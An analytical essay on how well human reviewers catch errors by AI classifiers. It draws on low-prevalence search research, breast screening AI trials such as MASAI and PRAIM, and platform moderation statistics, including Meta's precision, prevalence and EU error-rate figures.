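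The effect also occurs in trained professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' ordinary work, where about 1% of cases have cancer. Radiologists missed fewer of the cancers when they read the same mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer. The two settings differed in other ways, but the researchers argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

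According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare, drivers are less likely to notice rare hazards, and the effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one raised detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. That remedy was occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

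When reviewers check an AI's decisions, the rare target is a mistake by the AI. Most research on rare targets concerns visual search, so it may not apply fully to people reading insurance claims. Rarity can lead people to miss targets, but Cox contrasts this with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their definition of something as it becomes rarer. A moderator who sees few real threats might start to treat rude posts as threats, and would then override the AI more often. Feedback may affect which way people shift, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

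An AI that filters out normal cases should help reviewers by making abnormal cases a larger share of what they see, but removing only some of the normal cases may not raise that share enough. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of chest X-rays with an abnormality at 1% to 20%. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and an AI removes only half of the normal ones, the abnormal share rises from 2% to about 4%. To raise it to 10%, the AI would have to remove 800 normal X-rays without removing any abnormal ones.

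There is little direct evidence of what happens to reviewers who see only the cases AI sends them. The fact-checking experiment comes close, but both true and false statements were common in it. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) calls for studies to measure how AI output changes readers' behaviour in routine practice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, but they kept the share of positive images at 20%, so the experiment can't show what happens when triage changes that share.

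Epping and colleagues also warn that missed rare events can end up in the data used to train AI. An insurer that retrained its AI on reviewers' decisions would be treating every error they missed as a correct decision.

### When a longer queue corrects fewer errors

If reviewers make no mistaken overrides, the override rate per reviewed case is the share of decisions in the queue that are wrong, π, multiplied by the detection rate. The low-prevalence effect makes the detection rate depend on π:

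R = π × d(π)

Adding easy cases to the queue lowers π. If reviewers then miss more of the errors, *d* falls too, and the override rate drops further than calculated earlier.

If the insurer adds band B to the queue of C and D, the share of wrong decisions in the queue falls from 23.3% to 11.3%. If reviewers still detected 80% of errors, they would correct one more error for every 31 extra reviews, as before. If the detection rate fell to 70%, they would correct only one more for every 71, and each extra correction would cost about $710 instead of $310.

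If the reviewers' detection rate fell below 62%, the insurer would pay for 25,000 extra reviews and end up with more uncorrected errors than it started with. The laboratory results suggest that such a large fall is unlikely, since misses rose by only nine percentage points when targets fell from 50% of trials to 10%. But a long queue may also tire reviewers, and those experiments did not measure the combined effect of rare targets and fatigue.

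Adding cases that contain no errors is worse, because no newly caught errors offset any fall in detection. In the earlier example, 15,000 error-free claims joined the queue and the override rate halved to 9.3% of reviewed claims, while the rate per decision stayed at 2.8%. If the extra claims also reduced the detection rate to 70%, the two rates would fall to 8.2% and 2.45%, and another 350 errors would stand. The lower rate per decision would make the reviewers look careless, and a manager might send them for retraining when it would be better to shorten the queue.

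Lowering the threshold should have the opposite effect. Errors become more common among the cases still sent for review, so reviewers look harder, and the override rate rises by more than the change in the error rate alone would explain. Some of the additional overrides may be mistaken, as happened when researchers temporarily made targets more common.

Case difficulty can counteract both effects. If errors in band B are easier to spot than those in band D, reviewers could catch a larger share of errors after band B is added to the queue, even if they check each claim less carefully. Reviewers with good information of their own, like the hotline staff, may also rely less on the AI.

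The insurer could measure the net effect by planting similar flawed claims in the queue before and after it moves the threshold. Planting too many would distort the test by making errors more common and reviewers more alert. In band A, where only 300 of 60,000 claims are wrong, 1,000 planted errors would raise the share of wrong decisions from 0.5% to 2.1%. Planting 50 would barely change that share, but a detection rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The insurer could get a more precise figure by planting a few dozen a month and combining the results over a year.

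## Breast screening trials with follow-up of low-risk cases

Breast screening programmes can learn about many of the errors that slip past their reviewers without planting errors or paying experts to recheck cases, as an insurer would have to. This is because a missed cancer keeps growing and may cause symptoms before the next scan. Doctors call a cancer found between two screening rounds an interval cancer. Registries record these cancers however much human attention the earlier scan received, so researchers can count errors even among scans that people barely looked at.

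The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of reading errors, because some tumours only become visible after the scan. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, scans with minimal signs and false negatives. Other reviews of this kind have found highly suspicious signs on about 20–30% of such scans. The count also leaves out some errors, because a slow-growing cancer that radiologists miss may cause no symptoms before the next round of screening detects it. Comparing the number of interval cancers between two similar groups of women can still show whether one way of reading scans misses more cancers.

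In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every scan, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 extra readings. Nearly all second readings are of healthy women's scans, so programmes short of radiologists want AI to choose which scans need one.

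### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Scans the software failed to score also went to two readers.

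Every scan in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test what happens when AI clears scans alone. Besides changing the number of readers, the trial showed radiologists in the AI group the risk score. On scans that scored 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. The trial compared this combination with double reading, so a clinic that copied the triage but left out the marks could get worse results.

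Lång and colleagues checked safety after about 80,000 women had joined. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 5.4–6.9), compared with 5.1 (4.4–5.8) for double reading. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group (2.0–2.3%) and 2.0% in the double-reading group (1.9–2.2%). In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false positive, meaning a recall that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings.

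*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) repeated these comparisons for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. The table combines their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

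| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.09% | 1.94% | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 1.46% | 1.45% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
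| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) | 1.09 |

The best estimate is that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval extends to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48).

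The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of about 420 in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Randomisation should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so without AI, most of the additional ones would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

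### Recalls at low and high scores

MASAI's software scored scans but did not decide whom to recall. Even so, recalling a woman after a low score resembles an override, as does not recalling her after a very high one. In the safety analysis, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose scans scored 1 to 9. About a quarter of those recalls were because of symptoms the women had reported, which the software had no access to. Radiologists recalled 14.5% of the women whose scans scored 10.

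For roughly the most suspicious 1% of scans, the instructions told radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189 of 490 women and did not recall the other 301, an override rate of 61%. The same radiologists, using the same software, went against its signal on about 1% of one set of scans and 61% of another. Of the 189 women they recalled, 136 had cancer. Checking whether they were right about the other 301 would require cancer registry data.

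Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to influence how they read. They expected radiologists to be less likely to recall women whose scans were marked low-risk, which would reduce false positives, and to miss fewer cancers in scans marked high-risk. They were effectively trying to use the low-prevalence effect. However, a radiologist could dismiss a real cancer because the score is low, and the recall figures would not show that mistake.

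### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every scan, and they could choose, scan by scan, whether to use software from Vara, a company that had staff on the research team. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the software.

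The software tagged 59% of the AI group's scans as "normal". It also had a safety net for the scans it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read each of these scans without help. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

The safety net triggered on 3,959 scans, or 1.5%. The radiologist using the software had already found 1,726 of these suspicious, so no alert appeared. Radiologists saw the alert on the other 2,233 and accepted it on 1,077, or 48%. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist, who read independently, might have caught some.

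Radiologists accepted the alert 48% of the time and overrode it the other 52%. Those 1,156 rejections could be sensible refusals to recall healthy women or could include cancers that radiologists missed twice. Eisemann and colleagues planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading scans tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. Faster reading saves work when the tag is right but leaves less chance of catching a wrong tag. The software also classified scans in the control group, so we can compare what happened to "normal" scans with and without it.

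| Scans the AI classed as normal | Read with the software | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists who used the software recalled slightly more of the women whose scans it had tagged "normal", but found cancer at little more than half the control group's rate. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag could have led them to overlook some. However, the numbers are small, and radiologists who noticed something odd in a "normal" scan may have switched to their usual viewer, which had better tools. That would have moved cancers into the control group. Comparing recall rates alone would not reveal a problem, but data on interval cancers would help determine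 whether radiologists missed cancers.

Overall, after statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a rate 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8% higher). The recall rate was 2.5% lower in the AI group (confidence interval 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher).

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag before they chose their software. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and the rest in their old one, which left the control group with more of the suspicious scans. The AI group's recall rate was 16% higher than the control group's before adjustment and lower after it. Eisemann and colleagues discovered the habit during the study and replaced their original analysis with one that weighted scans by reader and by whether the AI had tagged them normal.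 In a placebo test, the new method showed almost no effect where none should exist. This is reassuring, but such a test can't rule out every difference between scans that radiologists sorted themselves.

### What it costs to leave low scores unread

The next step would be to have no one read low-risk scans. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, estimated the effect of this by running Transpara on old scans from Stavanger. Two radiologists had read each scan without AI, and the cancer registry showed which women later had interval cancers. The sample contained 949 cancers found at screening, 305 interval cancers and 12,642 scans from women without cancer.

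Koch and colleagues considered leaving scores 1 to 5 unread. Their counts for each score also show what higher cut-offs would do.

| Scores left unread | Share of all examinations | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 54% | 15 (1.6%) | 74 (24.3%) |
| 1 to 7 | 68% | 26 (2.7%) | 109 (35.7%) |
| 1 to 9 | 84% | 69 (7.3%) | 183 (60.0%) |

Cancer is far more common in the sample than in ordinary screening, where cut-off 5 would remove closer to 58% of examinations. The percentages of cancers don't depend on how many healthy women the researchers included.

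Radiologists found the 15 screen-detected cancers, which would be missed if nobody read those scans. Most of the 74 interval cancers would not be an additional loss, since both radiologists had already cleared the scans for 70 of them. But judging an AI only by the cancers that people found makes it look better. On that basis, the cut-off misses 1.6% of cancers, compared with 7.1% (89 of 1,254) when interval cancers are included.

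As the cut-off rises, each further increase also misses more cancers per examination saved. Moving it from 5 to 7 would save another 1,921 examinations in the sample and miss 11 screen-detected cancers. Moving it from 7 to 9 would save 2,345 and miss 43. In MASAI, the cancer detection rate also rose steeply at the highest scores, from about one in every 5,000 scans that scored 1 to 7 to one in every 212 that scored 8 or 9.

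A count of missed cancers doesn't show how dangerous they are, and an AI that finds more cancers overall can still miss some of the aggressive ones. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read scans from 15,356 women in Germany without seeing the results from Transpara, an AI that scored the same scans. Together they found 115 cancers. If the clinic had left scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread, it would have missed only four of these, but three were triple-negative, an aggressive type that accounted for just 12 of the 115. None of the ten cancers that only the AI found was triple-negative, though these numbers are very small.

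*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, March 2026) describes a prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women. Transpara, an AI system, cleared the low-risk scans without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Neither rate shows how many cancers were found later in women whose scans only the AI had read. Detection and recall increased only with ordinary mammography, and stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of the scan.

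PRAIM simulated a similar policy, in which nobody read the scans tagged normal. Detection was 16.7% higher than in the control group, barely different from the 17.6% without that policy, but the recall rate was 15% lower than the control group's. Recalls rose with AI clearance in Spain and fell in the German simulation, while detection rose in both. The recall rate depends on how many scans radiologists stop reading and how they treat the ones they still read.

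According to Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an Italian guideline panel suggests using AI, as MASAI did, to decide whether one or two people read each scan, so a person still reads every scan.

### Would the recall rate reveal a bad threshold?

Throughout MASAI, the clinic monitored its recall rate, which had averaged 2.1% before the trial. The researchers treated a fall below that level as a possible sign that radiologists were finding fewer cancers. The trial's figures suggest that the rate could easily have stayed at or above 2.1% even if radiologists had been finding fewer cancers.

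In the safety analysis, single readers found 30 cancers in scans that scored 8 or 9. If they had missed all 30 because those scans needed a second reader, recalls in the AI group would have dropped from 861 to 831, or from 2.15% to 2.08% of women. That is still about the clinic's usual rate and above the control group's 2.04%. The detection rate would also have remained higher than with double reading, at 5.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.1.

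If all 30 cancers had been diagnosed as interval cancers before the next screening, they would have raised the final interval cancer rate from 1.55 to 2.30 per 1,000 women, which is 31% above the control group's rate and well above the 20% limit. If only half had been diagnosed by then, the rate would have been 9% above the control group's. The trial would still have failed to show that AI-supported screening was safe enough, because the confidence interval would have crossed the limit.

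The acceptance rate of PRAIM's safety net would be even less useful for this purpose, because the safety net and the "normal" tag have separate thresholds at opposite ends of the scale. If Vara set the normal threshold so badly that the software tagged hundreds of cancers as normal, none of those scans would trigger an alert, and radiologists could still accept 48% of the alerts they saw.

Interval cancers are also a limited measure, chiefly because they are rare. Among 100,000 women with the cancer rates of MASAI's control group, screening would find about 500 cancers, and 176 more would appear between rounds. On the Norwegian figures, leaving scans with scores of 1 to 5 unread would miss about eight of the 500. Interval cancers would then rise to 184 at most, but chance alone could move the total by 26 in either direction. Leaving scores 1 to 9 unread could add 36 interval cancers, which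 would be easier to notice. A programme can learn more by counting interval cancers separately for each score. It would then see whether they were increasing among scans read by one person or by nobody, even if better reading of high-risk scans kept the overall total steady.

Follow-up is also slow. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A threshold can become unsuitable much sooner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography AI on live cases without letting it affect care, the mix of scans differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed resetting. Early checks on cancer detection at each score are therefore still useful, even though they miss any cancers the radiologists miss.

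Software also changes while researchers wait for results. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 44.5% with version 2.1 and 45.0% with version 1.7.

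## Content moderation statistics from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

A post that software wrongly removes from Facebook can stay removed permanently, because the company learns of the mistake only if the author appeals or its own checks find it, whereas a cancer that radiologists miss is usually discovered eventually. Platforms publish how many posts they remove and restore, but the number restored depends heavily on whether authors can appeal. In spring 2020, the pandemic disrupted both human review and appeals.

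### Appeals in spring 2020

On YouTube, software normally flags suspect videos and people decide whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in an ordinary quarter. With most reviewers at home, YouTube could either remove only the videos its remaining staff had time to check or let software remove videos without human review. It chose the second, knowing that more harmless videos would be removed. Between April and June it removed about twice as many videos as in the previous quarter.

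YouTube expected more mistakes, so it assigned extra staff to appeals. The number of appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. We would expect this if mistakes that reviewers used to catch before removal were now reaching the appeals team. But people appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so appeals reversed fewer than 1.5% of all removals. YouTube had also stopped giving most channels a strike, its formal penalty, when software alone removed a video, so channel owners had less reason to appeal.

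Facebook, which also owns Instagram, sent its reviewers home in March 2020. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) says that the company could not always offer appeals after that, though people could still tell it that they disagreed. Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. The table uses figures from the same report and from EFF, an American digital rights group.

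| | Removed, Jan–Mar | Restored, Jan–Mar | Removed, Apr–Jun | Restored, Apr–Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | about 1 million | 16,200 on appeal | 479,400 | 10 |
| Instagram, terrorism | 440,600 | 500 on appeal, 190 otherwise | 388,800 | 70 |
| Facebook, terrorism | 6.3 million | 199,200 | 8.7 million | 533,000 without an appeal |

Instagram restored 10 items in the second quarter that it had removed for child nudity and exploitation. At its earlier restoration rate, it would have restored about 7,800. Anyone judging the software by its restored posts would have concluded that it had become almost perfect, even though people were checking it least at that time.

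Facebook's terrorism figures don't fit this pattern. Facebook restored about 3% of the number it removed in the first quarter and 6% in the second, and none of those 533,000 restorations followed an appeal. Some may have started with a user's complaint that Facebook did not count as an appeal. Others may have come in bulk, since its software removes near-identical copies of known posts, and correcting one wrong entry could restore thousands. A company can evidently find many of its own mistakes without appeals, but Instagram restored very few posts that way.

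The comparison is good evidence that recorded corrections can collapse when appeals close, but not of how many mistakes the software made. Instagram removed only half as much in the child nudity category, and Rosen writes that it put the most harmful content first, which may have been easier to judge. Some posts restored in one quarter may have been removed the quarter before. Facebook also had too few reviewers to estimate how often people saw forbidden nudity or violence, which was its main check on posts left up.

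### Meta's higher threshold for automated removal

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would require much higher confidence before its software removed a post. For less serious violations, it would rely more on users to report posts before it acted. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this a tradeoff that would catch "less bad stuff".

Raising an escalation threshold sends more cases to people, but raising a removal threshold may not, because a post that falls just short of it may stay up without anyone looking at it. Meta did add layers of review before some removals, but much of the change meant making fewer decisions.

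Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, of which 850 break the rules. Raising its confidence threshold leaves up the 400 posts with the lowest confidence scores, 300 of which break the rules. The filter now removes 600 posts, 550 of them correctly. Mistaken removals fall from 150 to 50, and the share of removals that are correct rises from 85% to 92%. The filter is no better at telling violations from acceptable posts, and 300 more violations stay up. Appeals and restorations would probably fall too, because fewer people would have had a post wrongly removed.

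In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. By the end of March it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, and removals, appeals and restorations had fallen in many policy areas. By August it had cut mistakes there by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

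Removals also fell between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. On Facebook and Instagram combined, removals for hateful conduct dropped from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action against bullying and harassment dropped from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million.

Halving the number of mistakes does not necessarily make each removal more reliable. If 15% of the 7.4 million hateful conduct removals had been wrong, there would have been 1.11 million mistakes. Half as many mistakes among the later 3.4 million removals would raise the error rate to 16%, while a 75% cut in mistakes would lower it to 8%. The calculation is only illustrative, because the removal figures are worldwide and Meta's claim is about the United States.

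Besides changing the threshold, Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and gave others more information to work with. Its figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

### Precision and prevalence

Since late 2025 Meta has published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Reviewers label a sample of the posts Meta has acted on, and if two of them disagree, a third decides (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Precision measures mistaken removals better than an appeal overturn rate does, because it includes posts whose users never appealed.

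Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. It also put mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all posts. This error rate is much smaller because it divides the mistakes by everything people posted, not just by what was removed. It still allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

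Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Mistakes on Instagram had therefore fallen from as much as 13% of removals to about 8%. Some of that drop could reflect a change in coverage, since the measure initially left out a minority of enforcement actions and Meta was working to include them.

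An average can also hide a brief rise in mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

Precision doesn't account for posts that Meta left up, so a filter that removed only the hundred most blatant violations on Facebook could have 100% precision and still miss almost all the others. Meta's other main measure, prevalence, is the estimated share of views that are of violating content, which Meta calculates by having a sample labelled. Because prevalence is based on what people see, it can include posts that no software flagged and no reviewer opened, which makes it the closest thing in Meta's statistics to below-threshold testing.

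Prevalence counts views rather than posts, so one violating post with a million views counts as much as a million violating posts with one view each. This is useful to a company that wants to know how much harmful material reaches people. It does not measure how many violations the software missed, and wrongly removed posts do not affect it.

Meta described prevalence as largely stable after it raised the threshold, but violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

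| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, a drawback Zuckerberg had predicted. It is unclear how much of the whole increase came from the threshold, because Meta retrained its reviewers in the third quarter, and reviewers who recognise more violations in a sample raise measured prevalence even if nothing on the platform has changed. Meta gave the same reason for an apparent rise in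 nudity on Instagram at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%.

Changed labelling could also affect precision. If the same stricter reviewers checked a sample of removals, they would agree with more of them, and precision would rise without any change in the software. A company could check for this by having its retrained reviewers relabel an old sample and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

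Meta also loosened its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025 to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender, according to its *Human rights report* for that year. A post that the old policy banned and the new one allows no longer adds to prevalence, however many people see it. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, argues that Meta's reported stability therefore probably doesn't reflect what is happening on its platforms.

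*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. This doesn't prove Meta's figures wrong, because Meta estimates views of posts that break its current rules, while the Center counted comments it considered hateful.

### AI-first enforcement

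Meta began a larger change in March 2026, when it set out plans for "AI-first enforcement". *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that a new system will take over only after it has consistently done better than the existing process in all of Meta's tests, which compare its decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. People still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against losing an account and decisions about reports to law enforcement.

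heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta had already started using language models to remove posts from review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. As in the insurer's queue, removing these posts raises the share of violations among those that people review. Sending the easy violations to AI as well would lower that share. A reviewer's 2026 record is therefore hard to compare with their 2024 record, even if they applied the same rules in both years.

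Meta supports the change mainly with its own tests. It reports that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Moving a threshold could not by itself reduce both kinds of error this much.

An average improvement can still leave some users worse off. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 in widely spoken languages and 20 in others. If AI makes 57 in the first group and 30 in the second, total mistakes fall by 13%, but mistakes in the less common languages rise by half. Staff complaints suggest something similar may be happening at Meta. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian report in which employees said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English,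 and removed posts it should have left up. They also described teams that had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

Smaller teams make mistakes harder to count and to correct. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that when people lose accounts by mistake, AI often handles their appeals too. Meta's policy is that people make the final decision on such appeals, but a user who gives up after an automated refusal may never reach a human reviewer. When AI decides an appeal, the overturn rate measures how often two automated decisions differ, and a low rate could mean that both systems have the same fault.

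The same problem could affect prevalence. In March, Meta announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report. In that report, the reported prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The fall may be entirely real, but if similar models remove posts and label the sample, a violation that both miss will stay up and be left out of the estimate. Human labels on part of the sample would show whether this was happening.

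### What the EU error rates count

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first figures in a common format, for the second half of 2025. They include recall, the share of violating content that the software catches.

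| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software can miss almost half of all violations and still have a reported accuracy of 100%, because violations are rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules and the software removes 54 posts, 52 of them correctly, it misses 48 violations and wrongly removes 2 posts. That is 50 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

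Together, YouTube's figures imply that about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and that the software caught almost none of them. Software that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. YouTube's recall for ads was 99.96%, so the low recall for ordinary videos may reflect how YouTube defined or counted automated decisions rather than how well its software works.

TikTok and Facebook probably measured different things, which may explain why TikTok appears to catch far more. If TikTok's three figures describe one set of items, about 96% of those items broke its rules, which cannot be true of everything people post on TikTok. The company may have measured recall mainly on videos that were already under suspicion. In that case, the 93.8% largely leaves out violations in videos that raised no suspicion, just as a scan can look accurate because doctors rarely take biopsies from patients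 with normal results.

Trujillo and colleagues also found that platforms give inconsistent accounts of which decisions they automate. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in these reports, but marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. Outsiders cannot calculate an override rate without a consistent record of which decisions people made.

Before adopting the common format, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. But for Facebook posts in individual languages, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian.

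Even the lowest of these rates is above the overall rate of 4.1%, probably because the overall rate includes closed accounts. In those six months, Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in the EU and removed 19 million posts. The number of accounts Facebook restored after complaints was only 0.8% of the number closed, so including accounts would lower the overall rate. That makes the overall rate a poor guide to how often Facebook restores Italian users' posts.

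The same report gives figures by type of violation for ordinary Facebook posts removed in the EU, whether by software or by people.

| Reason for removal | Share removed by software | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
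| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0 |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| All reasons | 81% | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3 |

Facebook reversed 94% of appealed cybersecurity removals and 12% of appealed hateful conduct removals, yet it restored 2.5 posts per 100 removals in both categories. This is because few people appealed cybersecurity removals, while many appealed hateful conduct removals. These rates don't measure the share of removals that were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. The figures are also slightly mismatched, since some appeals concern posts that Facebook removed before January.

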